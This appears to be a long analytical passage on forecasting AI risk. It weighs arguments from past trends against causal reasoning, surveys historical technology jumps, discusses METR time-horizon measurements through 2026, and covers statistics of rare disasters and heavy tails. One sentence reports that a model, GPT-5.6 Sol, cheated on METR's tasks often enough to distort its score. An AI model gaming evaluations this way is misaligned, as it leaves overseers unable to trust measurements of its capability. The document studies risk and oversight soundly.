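In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira asks what rule lets us infer the next economic era from past ones. If the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, you would judge whether it would kill everyone on Earth by working out the effects of the energy released and of losing a region 300 miles wide. You would not argue that economic transitions have always taken years, that the bomb would transform the economy in minutes, and that human extinction is therefore unlikely.

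Everyone agrees that economic trends are irrelevant here, but Shapira points out that we know this through causal reasoning. We set the trend aside only after thinking about what the bomb would physically do and seeing that it has nothing to do with the causes of economic growth. If we need causal reasoning to decide whether a trend applies, we can't use the trend to avoid that reasoning.

The example doesn't show that AI is like a bomb. A defender of Hanson can reply that companies build, sell and improve AI as a product, so economic history is relevant to it in a way it isn't to an explosion. I think this reply is reasonable, but it is a causal claim, and a critic may ask whether it still holds for a model that does its own research inside one company.

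Shapira accepts the use of past cases for one purpose, correcting a known bias. People usually underestimate how long a project will take, and they predict better when they ask how long their last one took. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes a study in which students expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had also usually finished those one day before the deadline.

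Yudkowsky argues that past essays are a good guide to the next one because there are many of them, they are about as similar to the next essay as to each other, and much the same forces act on all of them. He compares this to drawing balls from one barrel. Foraging, farming and industry are at most three draws, and it is unclear whether self-improving AI comes from the same barrel.

People can also choose the set of past cases that gives the answer they want, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the cases they chose. Hanson compares advanced AI with the start of farming and predicts much faster growth across the whole economy. Another writer compared belief in an intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, and predicted that nothing would happen. Yudkowsky's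 own candidates would be the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the old patterns were useless as a guide.

Hanson objected that he had argued about much more than growth statistics and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees the difference between forecasting from past cases and causal forecasting as one of degree. The first uses simple features that have proved useful elsewhere, while the second tends to need longer chains of inference and more abstract concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". He asks how well those concepts have worked when other people used them. Yudkowsky claims only that causal reasoning supports weak and vague predictions about AI, which is an important concession because he expects an explosion.

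### Failed warnings and safe doses

Hanson also argues from earlier alarms about automation, which he writes have recurred roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to wrongly fear that machines would soon do all human work.

The writer Scott Alexander explains in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* why such a record can mislead. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was never wrong, because the doctor claimed only that each dose might be unsafe.

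Alexander uses numbers to show how much a safe outcome should count as evidence. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 2% risk of disaster or no risk at all. After three safe steps, the probability you give to the 2% risk should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. If you had instead been choosing between a 90% risk per step and no risk, the probability of the 90% risk would fall from 50% to about 0.1%. Safe outcomes should therefore ruin the reputation of people who were sure of disaster, but hardly affect that of people who gave it a small chance. The calculation of how much risk a long safe record can rule out comes later in this report.

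The drug example relies on the fact that every substance becomes toxic at some dose. Alexander thinks AI is similar, since it would be surprising if it never became powerful enough to be dangerous. But a powerful AI may still be controllable. Developers can learn from each model how to handle the next, so the safe "dose" may rise over time. Neither the patient's good health nor the doctor's caution shows whether the safe dose will rise faster than the actual dose.

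Lists of foolish fears are also subject to survivorship bias, because they include only technologies that turned out to be acceptable. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, recalled that people had once feared writing, the printing press, trains and computers. When the warnings were right, as with passenger airships and certain pesticides, society gave up or restricted the technology, so it doesn't appear on these lists. Looking only at the listed cases makes it seem that nearly every feared technology turns out fine. Human extinction would be the most extreme omission, because nobody would survive to record it.

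Measuring how often warnings come true would require collecting them as people make them, then counting both those that come true and those that don't. Hanson's series of automation scares comes closer to this than LeCun's list, because Hanson chose cases by whether people were afraid, not by whether the technology survived the fear. But these scares come every thirty years, so he has only about three cases before the present one.

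### When "AI is different" explains too much

Causal stories are still unreliable. Economists disagree about how much the internet added to economic output, even though it already exists and there are plenty of records to study. A story about a machine that nobody has built deserves less confidence. Each additional premise also makes a story less likely to be true. If each of the five premises behind the single-run scenario had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. The scenario therefore shouldn't be treated as certain, but a one-in-three chance of an intelligence explosion would still be worrying.

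People who fear AI can also dismiss every precedent by saying that AI is different. If told that factories took decades to adapt to electricity, they can answer that a superintelligence would find a way around the delay. If told that societies have kept powerful companies under control, they can answer that a superintelligence would be far more capable than any company. Each answer may be true, but if "AI is different" is accepted as a reply to every example, no evidence from the past could count against the fear. Present AI couldn't either, because it is not yet superintelligent.

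Hanson therefore puts the burden of proof on those who argue that AI is an exception. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most problems are better dealt with once they appear in a substantial form, and that the case for acting early on AI depends mostly on arguments that it is an exception.

This is a fair demand, and the more careful critics can meet it by naming the difference in advance and saying how to detect it. One such difference is that AI can do AI research, whereas electricity could not invent a better form of electricity. Researchers can measure how much of their work AI does and whether progress speeds up as a result. The claim that "a superintelligence would find a way" offers nothing to measure. Waiting for proof is also a better policy for slow-growing, reversible problems than for those that may be over within months.

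### Four questions to ask about a trend

A trend is good evidence about a new case if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Are the past cases about as similar to the new case as they are to each other? A student's essays are. The economic eras may not be.
2. Did somebody choose the cases without looking at how they turned out? A list of harmless inventions that people once feared fails this test.
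3. Would the measure have changed if the danger had been growing? World output might barely change while one company's AI improved a thousandfold.
4. Is whatever kept the trend going still in place? For AI, it might be the pace of human researchers, the supply of chips or competition between companies. Automated research would remove the first of these, so the trend would have to depend on the other two.

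## Checking how often trends have broken

How likely AI is to keep improving gradually depends partly on how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their trends. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such leaps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results.

### Jumps in past technology

The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. If the record speed of ships had been rising by 1 mph every decade and a new ship raised it by 5 mph, the jump would equal about 50 years of progress. This calculation required extending the old trend, and the researchers used their judgement to decide whether a straight line or an exponential curve fitted it better.

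They examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the strength of chess programs. Ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of schedule, and five clearly put one between 10 and 100 years ahead. Another 48 events also put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that Grace didn't find the departures remarkable.

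Nuclear weapons are one of the ten. A standard way to compare explosives is by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same effect as one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, this figure rose from 0.5 to 2. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons raised it to around 4,500, a 2,250-fold increase, or about 11 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling roughly every 500 years, that increase would have taken some 5,600 years. If the old trend was a straight line, it would have taken about three million years. Both estimates are well over a century.

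The jump is much less clear if you measure cost. Grace found that nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to blow things up than ordinary explosives, though the estimates are very uncertain.

The result for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, depends on which curve is used to extend the trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in. Extending their trend in the usual way puts the *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of its time. But warship growth had been accelerating along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not stay on that curve, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

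### A base rate for jumps

Grace reports that the average trend had a large, clear jump only about once in a thousand years, yet such jumps accounted for around 14% of all progress. Both figures can be true because a technology may improve slowly for centuries and then make a lot of progress at once.

The first rate is useful for estimating whether a jump will happen next year. The second is more relevant to an unsafe training run. AI will probably pass through many levels of ability within a few years, and we want to know whether it will jump to a particular level, such as being able to do AI research unaided, or reach it in small steps.

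However, 14% is probably too high a starting point, because AI Impacts picked trends in which it suspected a jump and offered a reward for suggestions. Of the trends it examined, 32% had at least one large, clear jump, but Grace warns that this figure is at best an upper bound for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, who also investigated some of the trends himself, tried to estimate the rate without choosing cases for their jumps and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%.

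Large jumps were also more common in trends for product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These averaged two large jumps per trend, compared with 0.3 for everything else. It's easier to push one feature to an extreme than to improve the whole product. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon, with a small payload and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. Similarly, a sudden leap on one AI test may be weak evidence of how useful the model is.

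A large jump in AI is therefore unlikely on this evidence, but not so unlikely that a developer could ignore it.

### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can) might arrive with an unusually large jump. AI Impacts found none of these reasons convincing but regards the question as open.

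One reason to expect a jump is that a company can copy a finished AI thousands of times. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that copying can make an existing jump bigger but can't create one. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it is only slightly better than the one it replaces.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple method, as Byrnes believes. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. A further argument is that humans suddenly pulled ahead of other apes. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, and that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

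On self-improving AI, AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely grow strong enough to dominate the world. It would reconsider if quantitative models of the self-improvement loop suggested very fast growth. It also accepts that such a loop might be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective" even if each step were only slightly faster than the last, so its scepticism about jumps does not fully answer Good's argument.

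AI Impacts also described the base rate as "extremely low" when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave a general reason to expect few jumps. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is excellent at it. Christiano defended this argument in a long written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021.

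Christiano explains the exceptions as cases where easy gains had been neglected. Human abilities took off suddenly because evolution had not been selecting for them, just as a company that had neglected to hire salespeople would see its sales jump once it did. AI companies compete fiercely and spend heavily, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy gain for years.

Yudkowsky thinks this gives companies too much credit. He cites central banks and the response to Covid-19 as cases where well-funded institutions missed very important things, and he expects the path to advanced AI to include valuable ideas that hardly anyone is pursuing. He also suspects that general intelligence has a threshold. In a passage reproduced in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he compares it to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

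The history of crossing the Atlantic supports both. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in 1919, planes had become fast enough to cross at around four times the speed of the record-holding liner.

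Planes had improved step by step, as Christiano would expect, with many worse versions before the one that succeeded. The record for crossing the Atlantic still jumped, because planes had been improving faster than ships and overtook them. People who had plotted only the speed of ships would have had no warning. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles, which cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted that jump.

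The disagreement is partly about which trend to watch and whether anyone is watching it. If Byrnes is right, some obscure brain-like system that can't yet compete with language models will overtake them, much as planes overtook ships once they could cross the ocean. Christiano's argument is much stronger if the next big advance comes from improving language models, which thousands of people test every day.

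Events so far support Christiano on one important point, since AI that helps with AI research arrived before AI that can do all of it. But we can't tell from his argument how long AI will remain mediocre at research. Even in 2018 he expected gradual progress to be fast, with the world changing very quickly by the time AI reached human level.

### METR's time horizon

AI's own record is a more direct test. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon as a way of comparing models over many years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. Testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, run the model on the tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model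 itself works.

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about one hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have doubled almost three times by November 2026, reaching about seven hours. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

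METR changed its tasks between the one-hour and 27-hour results, so the two aren't directly comparable. Putting them on the same graph would imply 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much a change in tasks can matter. In that earlier update, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
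|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both sets of tasks, which suggests that AI progress did speed up. But the revised tasks also gave shorter doubling times than the original tasks for the same period. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, the November figure isn't the shortest doubling time METR has published. It confirms that growth is much faster than a doubling every seven months, but not that growth was still accelerating during 2026.

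The longest tasks are also the least reliable part of the measurement. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 12 hours, reaching 27 hours by November would mean a doubling every seven or eight months, no faster than the old trend. If it was 5.3, the doubling time would be just under four months. If it was 66, a value of 27 in November would make AI appear to have got worse.

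In June the old tasks failed to give a reliable score for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how the testers treated the cheating.

The speed-up is better supported than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data aren't enough to check this.

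A statistical effect may also have made progress look faster than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so AI crossed this easy range during the same years that growth seemed to accelerate. This may explain some of the speed-up since 2023, but not the rise from one hour to 27, which is entirely above that range.

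All of this concerns tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

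*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the time horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison is a serious objection to reading 27 hours as the length of research project that AI can take over. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress has sped up, because the real-work data cover only a few months and can't be compared with the pace of earlier years.

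### How forecasters moved during 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low. She noted that Opus 4.6 could already solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her January prediction, but the tasks had changed, so it's hard to say which of her views was right.

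The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Actual progress was slower at first. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

Then their forecasts began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised their dates for an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised tasks and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered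 the length of the tasks he thought such an AI would need to handle reliably, from three years to one.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had become less satisfied with the time horizon as a forecasting tool, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of programming. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

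The biggest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI for which a company would give up even the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

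Most of these revisions rest on METR's work and would share any flaw in it, so they are not independent evidence. They do show that even people who expected rapid progress could be surprised by its speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also warns against reading too much into the November figures. He takes them as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

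Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing power. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so METR's figures had not shown the slowdown by November.

### A bend without a jump

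By AI Impacts' standard, there has been no dramatic jump. At the old rate, going from one hour to 27 hours would have taken 33 months. It took 20, so AI is about 13 months ahead of the old trend, and it gained that lead over many models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noticed the same pattern a year earlier in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but there were no very large jumps, even though companies had scaled up their training enormously.

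It can be hard to tell a bend in a trend from a jump. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought it fitted a substantial jump followed by a steeper slope, but this is one reader's interpretation of a few data points. A deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no natural unit like the degree Celsius, so a step that looks large on one test can look small on another without either test being wrong.

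The ten-year threshold is also far too coarse for AI. With a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000. To count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' study, AI with a one-hour time horizon would have had to jump to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. A two-year jump, the kind to which Greenblatt gave a 10% chance, would multiply the time horizon by 11 and would not have counted. The low base rate is therefore evidence against very large jumps, but it provides very little evidence about smaller ones that could catch a developer unprepared.

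Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a recent change in the rate of progress is a reason to trust the old trend less.

Defenders of the argument from past trends can fairly say that weaker models have so far come before stronger ones and given some warning of them. But they can't infer from the old trend how long the warning will last. Suppose a government needs two years to pass and enforce a safety law. Over those two years, the time horizon would become 11 times as long if it doubled every seven months, and about 100 times as long if it doubled every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, lawmakers would have to write rules for models far beyond any they had seen, even if progress never jumped.

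## Calculating what a record without disasters shows

No training run has yet caused a catastrophe. Surgeons are in a similar position when a new operation has never gone badly wrong, and they can use a simple formula to estimate the highest plausible risk. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole surgery.

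The formula gives the highest risk per run that could exist before a clean record became surprising. If each run has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 safe runs, the risk could therefore still be 1% per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 runs would be about 40%.

This is an upper limit and may be far above the true risk. Ten harmless runs of a chess program would give an upper limit of 26% for the risk of catastrophe on the next run, which is absurd, because we know from how chess programs work that they can't do much harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all such knowledge, and warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people base further decisions on them. But other knowledge can raise the estimate, such as knowing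 that the next model will be able to do things no earlier one could.

### When later runs are more capable

The 3/n formula assumes that every run carries the same risk. Measuring risk as a hazard is useful here because hazards add up from one run to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures the risk of losing control over AI this way. A total hazard of h gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−h), so a 75% chance of disaster corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

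A record without disasters is compatible, at the 95% level, with a total past hazard of up to 3. Spread equally over 300 runs, that is 0.01 per run, or the 1% chance of disaster given earlier. If the hazard instead doubles with every run, the next run carries about as much hazard as all the earlier ones together, so its hazard could be 3 and its chance of disaster 95%. A longer record doesn't lower this limit, because the latest runs always make up most of the total. If the hazard grows by only 10% per run, the upper limit on the next run's chance of disaster still never falls below about 26%.

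Hazard may also fall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that safety research done now will keep protecting later models. It also includes a hazard that depends on how much capability developers add, however slowly they add it. If that hazard stayed the same per unit of capability, a training run that added as much capability as the previous ten combined would carry as much of this hazard as those ten did together.

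A safety record can still count as evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and must now drive in the same city in summer. The safety assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because the assessor still can't be sure that summer is no more dangerous.

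AI is a harder case. The car stays the same and summer roads are probably safer, but a larger training run produces a different system that may well be more dangerous.

Training runs may also resemble one another too closely to count as separate evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares two ways of judging software that keeps passing its tests. An assessor who treats the tests as independent becomes ever more certain that the software is safe, while a cautious assessor who doubts their independence gains confidence at first but eventually loses it altogether. This makes sense if a very long series of passes begins to suggest that the tests all check the same thing.

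### Power-law distributions

Counting safe runs also ignores how bad a disaster might be. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives height as an example of a quantity that stays close to a typical value. American men are about 180 cm tall, and even the most extreme exceptions differ from that by only about a factor of two. City sizes vary far more. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 people in 2000, but a significant share of the population lived in cities several orders of magnitude larger.

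City sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large cases are rare but common enough to dominate the total. The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest size to which the law applies, and a is the exponent. (Clauset and colleagues' exponent is larger by 1 because they define it for the probability density.) Extreme events are more common when a is smaller.

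A power-law distribution describes how often events of different sizes happen. It is easy to confuse with an AI scaling law, which also contains powers but relates a model's performance to its compute and data. A model's loss can therefore follow a smooth scaling law while the accidents it causes have a heavy tail.

Small differences in the exponent have large effects:

| | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 1.5 |
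|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding 10 times the minimum | 1 in 13 | 1 in 32 |
| Chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum | 1 in 160 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of exceeding 1,000 times the minimum | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Average size, in multiples of the minimum | 11 | 3 |

Events more than 1,000 times the minimum are about sixteen times as likely with an exponent of 1.1 as with 1.5. But you could hardly tell the two exponents apart from 20 events. The standard error of the estimated exponent is roughly a/√n, which is 0.25 for an exponent of 1.1 and 0.34 for 1.5, while the exponents differ by only 0.4. You also probably wouldn't have seen any event close to 1,000 times the minimum.

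As a rule of thumb, Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 observations. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the distribution is a power law. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution (whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and an exponential distribution. All three looked roughly straight on the graph researchers usually use to spot power laws.

### The dispute over war deaths

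The conclusion drawn from a period of peace can depend heavily on the choice of model. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the absence of a great-power war since 1945 is part of a decline in violence. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reply that a peace this short could easily be luck.

They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. By the same 3/n formula, with years in place of patients, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen would take about 280 years without such a war. Adjusting past death tolls to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years. The chance of sixty quiet years is then 18%,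 which is still far from conclusive evidence that the rate has fallen.

Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He found that they fit Lewis Fry Richardson's simple model, in which wars begin at random and their sizes have a heavy tail. But he cautions that the data contain few large wars, and that opposing trends could be hiding a real change.

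In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo slightly overstates the case when he writes that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". Sixty quiet years are about twice as likely if such wars have ended for good as if nothing has changed, so they are weak evidence for Pinker. Historians can also point to reasons why the European powers stopped fighting each other, and if those reasons are good, they support a lasting peace better than the quiet years do. Cirillo and Taleb concede that the data neither support nor contradict a real change.

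Their estimate of the tail matters more for AI. It corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67, and a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they capped deaths at 7.2 billion. For wars that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to the population of 2015, the calculated average was then 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million for the wars that actually happened. If their model is right, the historical average underestimates the danger by about half, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

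### Sizes of innovations

AI progress is more likely to include one enormous leap if the sizes of innovations also have a heavy tail. Their economic value fairly clearly has one. In 2000, the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff looked at eight sets of data on inventions and found that the top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. In AI, a few algorithms account for most of the measured gains in efficiency.

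This doesn't establish a power law. When Harhoff, Scherer and Katrin Vopel studied valuable German patents, a lognormal distribution fitted best, and it produces extreme values less often than a power law does. Money is also an imperfect measure of technical progress, because a small improvement to a popular product can earn more than a brilliant invention that nobody buys.

Grace's survey of past technologies measured technical jumps directly. It found 15 clear jumps of more than ten years, ten of which were over 100 years. If jump sizes follow a power law, these counts imply an exponent of only about 0.2. Adding the 48 jumps that Grace found less remarkable raises the exponent to about 0.8, assuming that none of them exceeded 100 years. Either exponent would make the average jump infinite, but both are only as reliable as the survey's choice of trends and its estimates of jump size. The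 sizes of innovations probably do have a heavy tail, but nobody knows how heavy it is for AI.

### How feedback produces extreme events

Heavy tails often arise when one event can set off others. Suppose each event triggers k further events on average. The first event leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on, so the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each event triggers k more on average, the expected total is 2 events at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, and 100 at k = 0.99. The expected total is infinite when k is 1 or more. At exactly k = 1, every chain of events eventually dies out, but the chance that it exceeds n events falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so small steps alone produce a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

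Uranium behaves like this, with neutrons as the events. A storeroom could have no accidents at k = 0.9 and become deadly after someone adds a few more boxes. The physicists at Oak Ridge could have learned almost nothing about how close the material was to the threshold of k = 1 by counting the days without an accident.

Even above the threshold, most chains die out. If each event triggers a Poisson-distributed number of others with an average of k = 1.1, about 82% of chains die out and the rest grow forever. You would have to see 16 chains in a row die out to rule out k = 1.1 with 95% confidence.

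AI research may have a threshold of its own, which the next section calculates. If it does, a record without disasters from below the threshold is little help in judging a run that crosses it. There could still be a warning, because the average total grows from 2 to 10 to 100 as k approaches the threshold. But people would notice it only if they measured k, which is how strongly one improvement leads to the next, and a large training run might raise k from 0.9 to 1.1 in a single step.

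### Fixing problems as they appear

Engineers learn from small failures before a disaster happens, and a defender of gradual progress would expect AI developers to do the same. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that this approach fails when most of the danger lies in rare, large events.

Wentworth imagines a fire insurance company that earns $2.5 million a month. It faces claims of about $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade, and in general N million dollars once every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few decades the yearly and ten-yearly fires have almost disappeared, but Wentworth calculates that the expected loss is still infinite. The company also no longer has medium-sized fires to remind it of the danger.

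If "once a decade" has its usual meaning, that claims reach at least that size once in ten years, these figures give an exponent of 1.5 and an average claim of $3 million a month, not an infinite one. The company still loses money, but preventing every fire up to $25 million would remove 80% of the expected loss and make it profitable. With an exponent of 1.1, preventing the same fires would remove only 28%. Wentworth's conclusion therefore holds for only some heavy tails, and 20 past fires would not be enough to tell the company whether it faced one of them.

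Several commenters objected that real losses have a maximum. For example, the company might owe at most $10 billion, if every insured building burned down. A maximum makes the average loss finite, but it can still be ruinous. Reading Wentworth's formula as a probability density gives an exponent of 0.5. With that exponent and a limit of $10 billion, the average loss would be about $200 million a month.

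Wentworth accepted that most losses are limited, but replied that long tails usually come from a huge number of unrelated rare problems, each of limited size. If a self-driving car has 100 subsystems and any six can combine to cause a failure, he counts a trillion possible failures (about 1.2 billion if the order doesn't matter). Fixing them one by one would never noticeably reduce the total. He made an exception for risks to humanity's survival, where the size of a single event is what matters. A limit on losses offers little reassurance there, because a loss within that limit could still kill everyone.

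One commenter pointed out that large technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. Wentworth replied that such software is full of bugs, which companies can tolerate because the bugs rarely kill anyone. This approach works less well where a single bug can be fatal. By his account, in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The problem took 45 minutes to fix, and by then the company was ruined.

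The commenter also doubted that an AI capable of causing extinction would fail in unusual situations, since it would have to be very good at handling new ones. Wentworth agreed about its abilities but not its aims, because an AI might understand perfectly what people want and still not be built to do it.

A result in software testing supports some of Wentworth's caution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a finding by Littlewood and Wright that when engineers fix a program that failed a test, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix made no difference than to start counting successes again from zero. AI developers who correct a model's bad behaviour could do the same until they have evidence that the correction works beyond the cases they tested.

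### Extreme-value forecasts of AI failures

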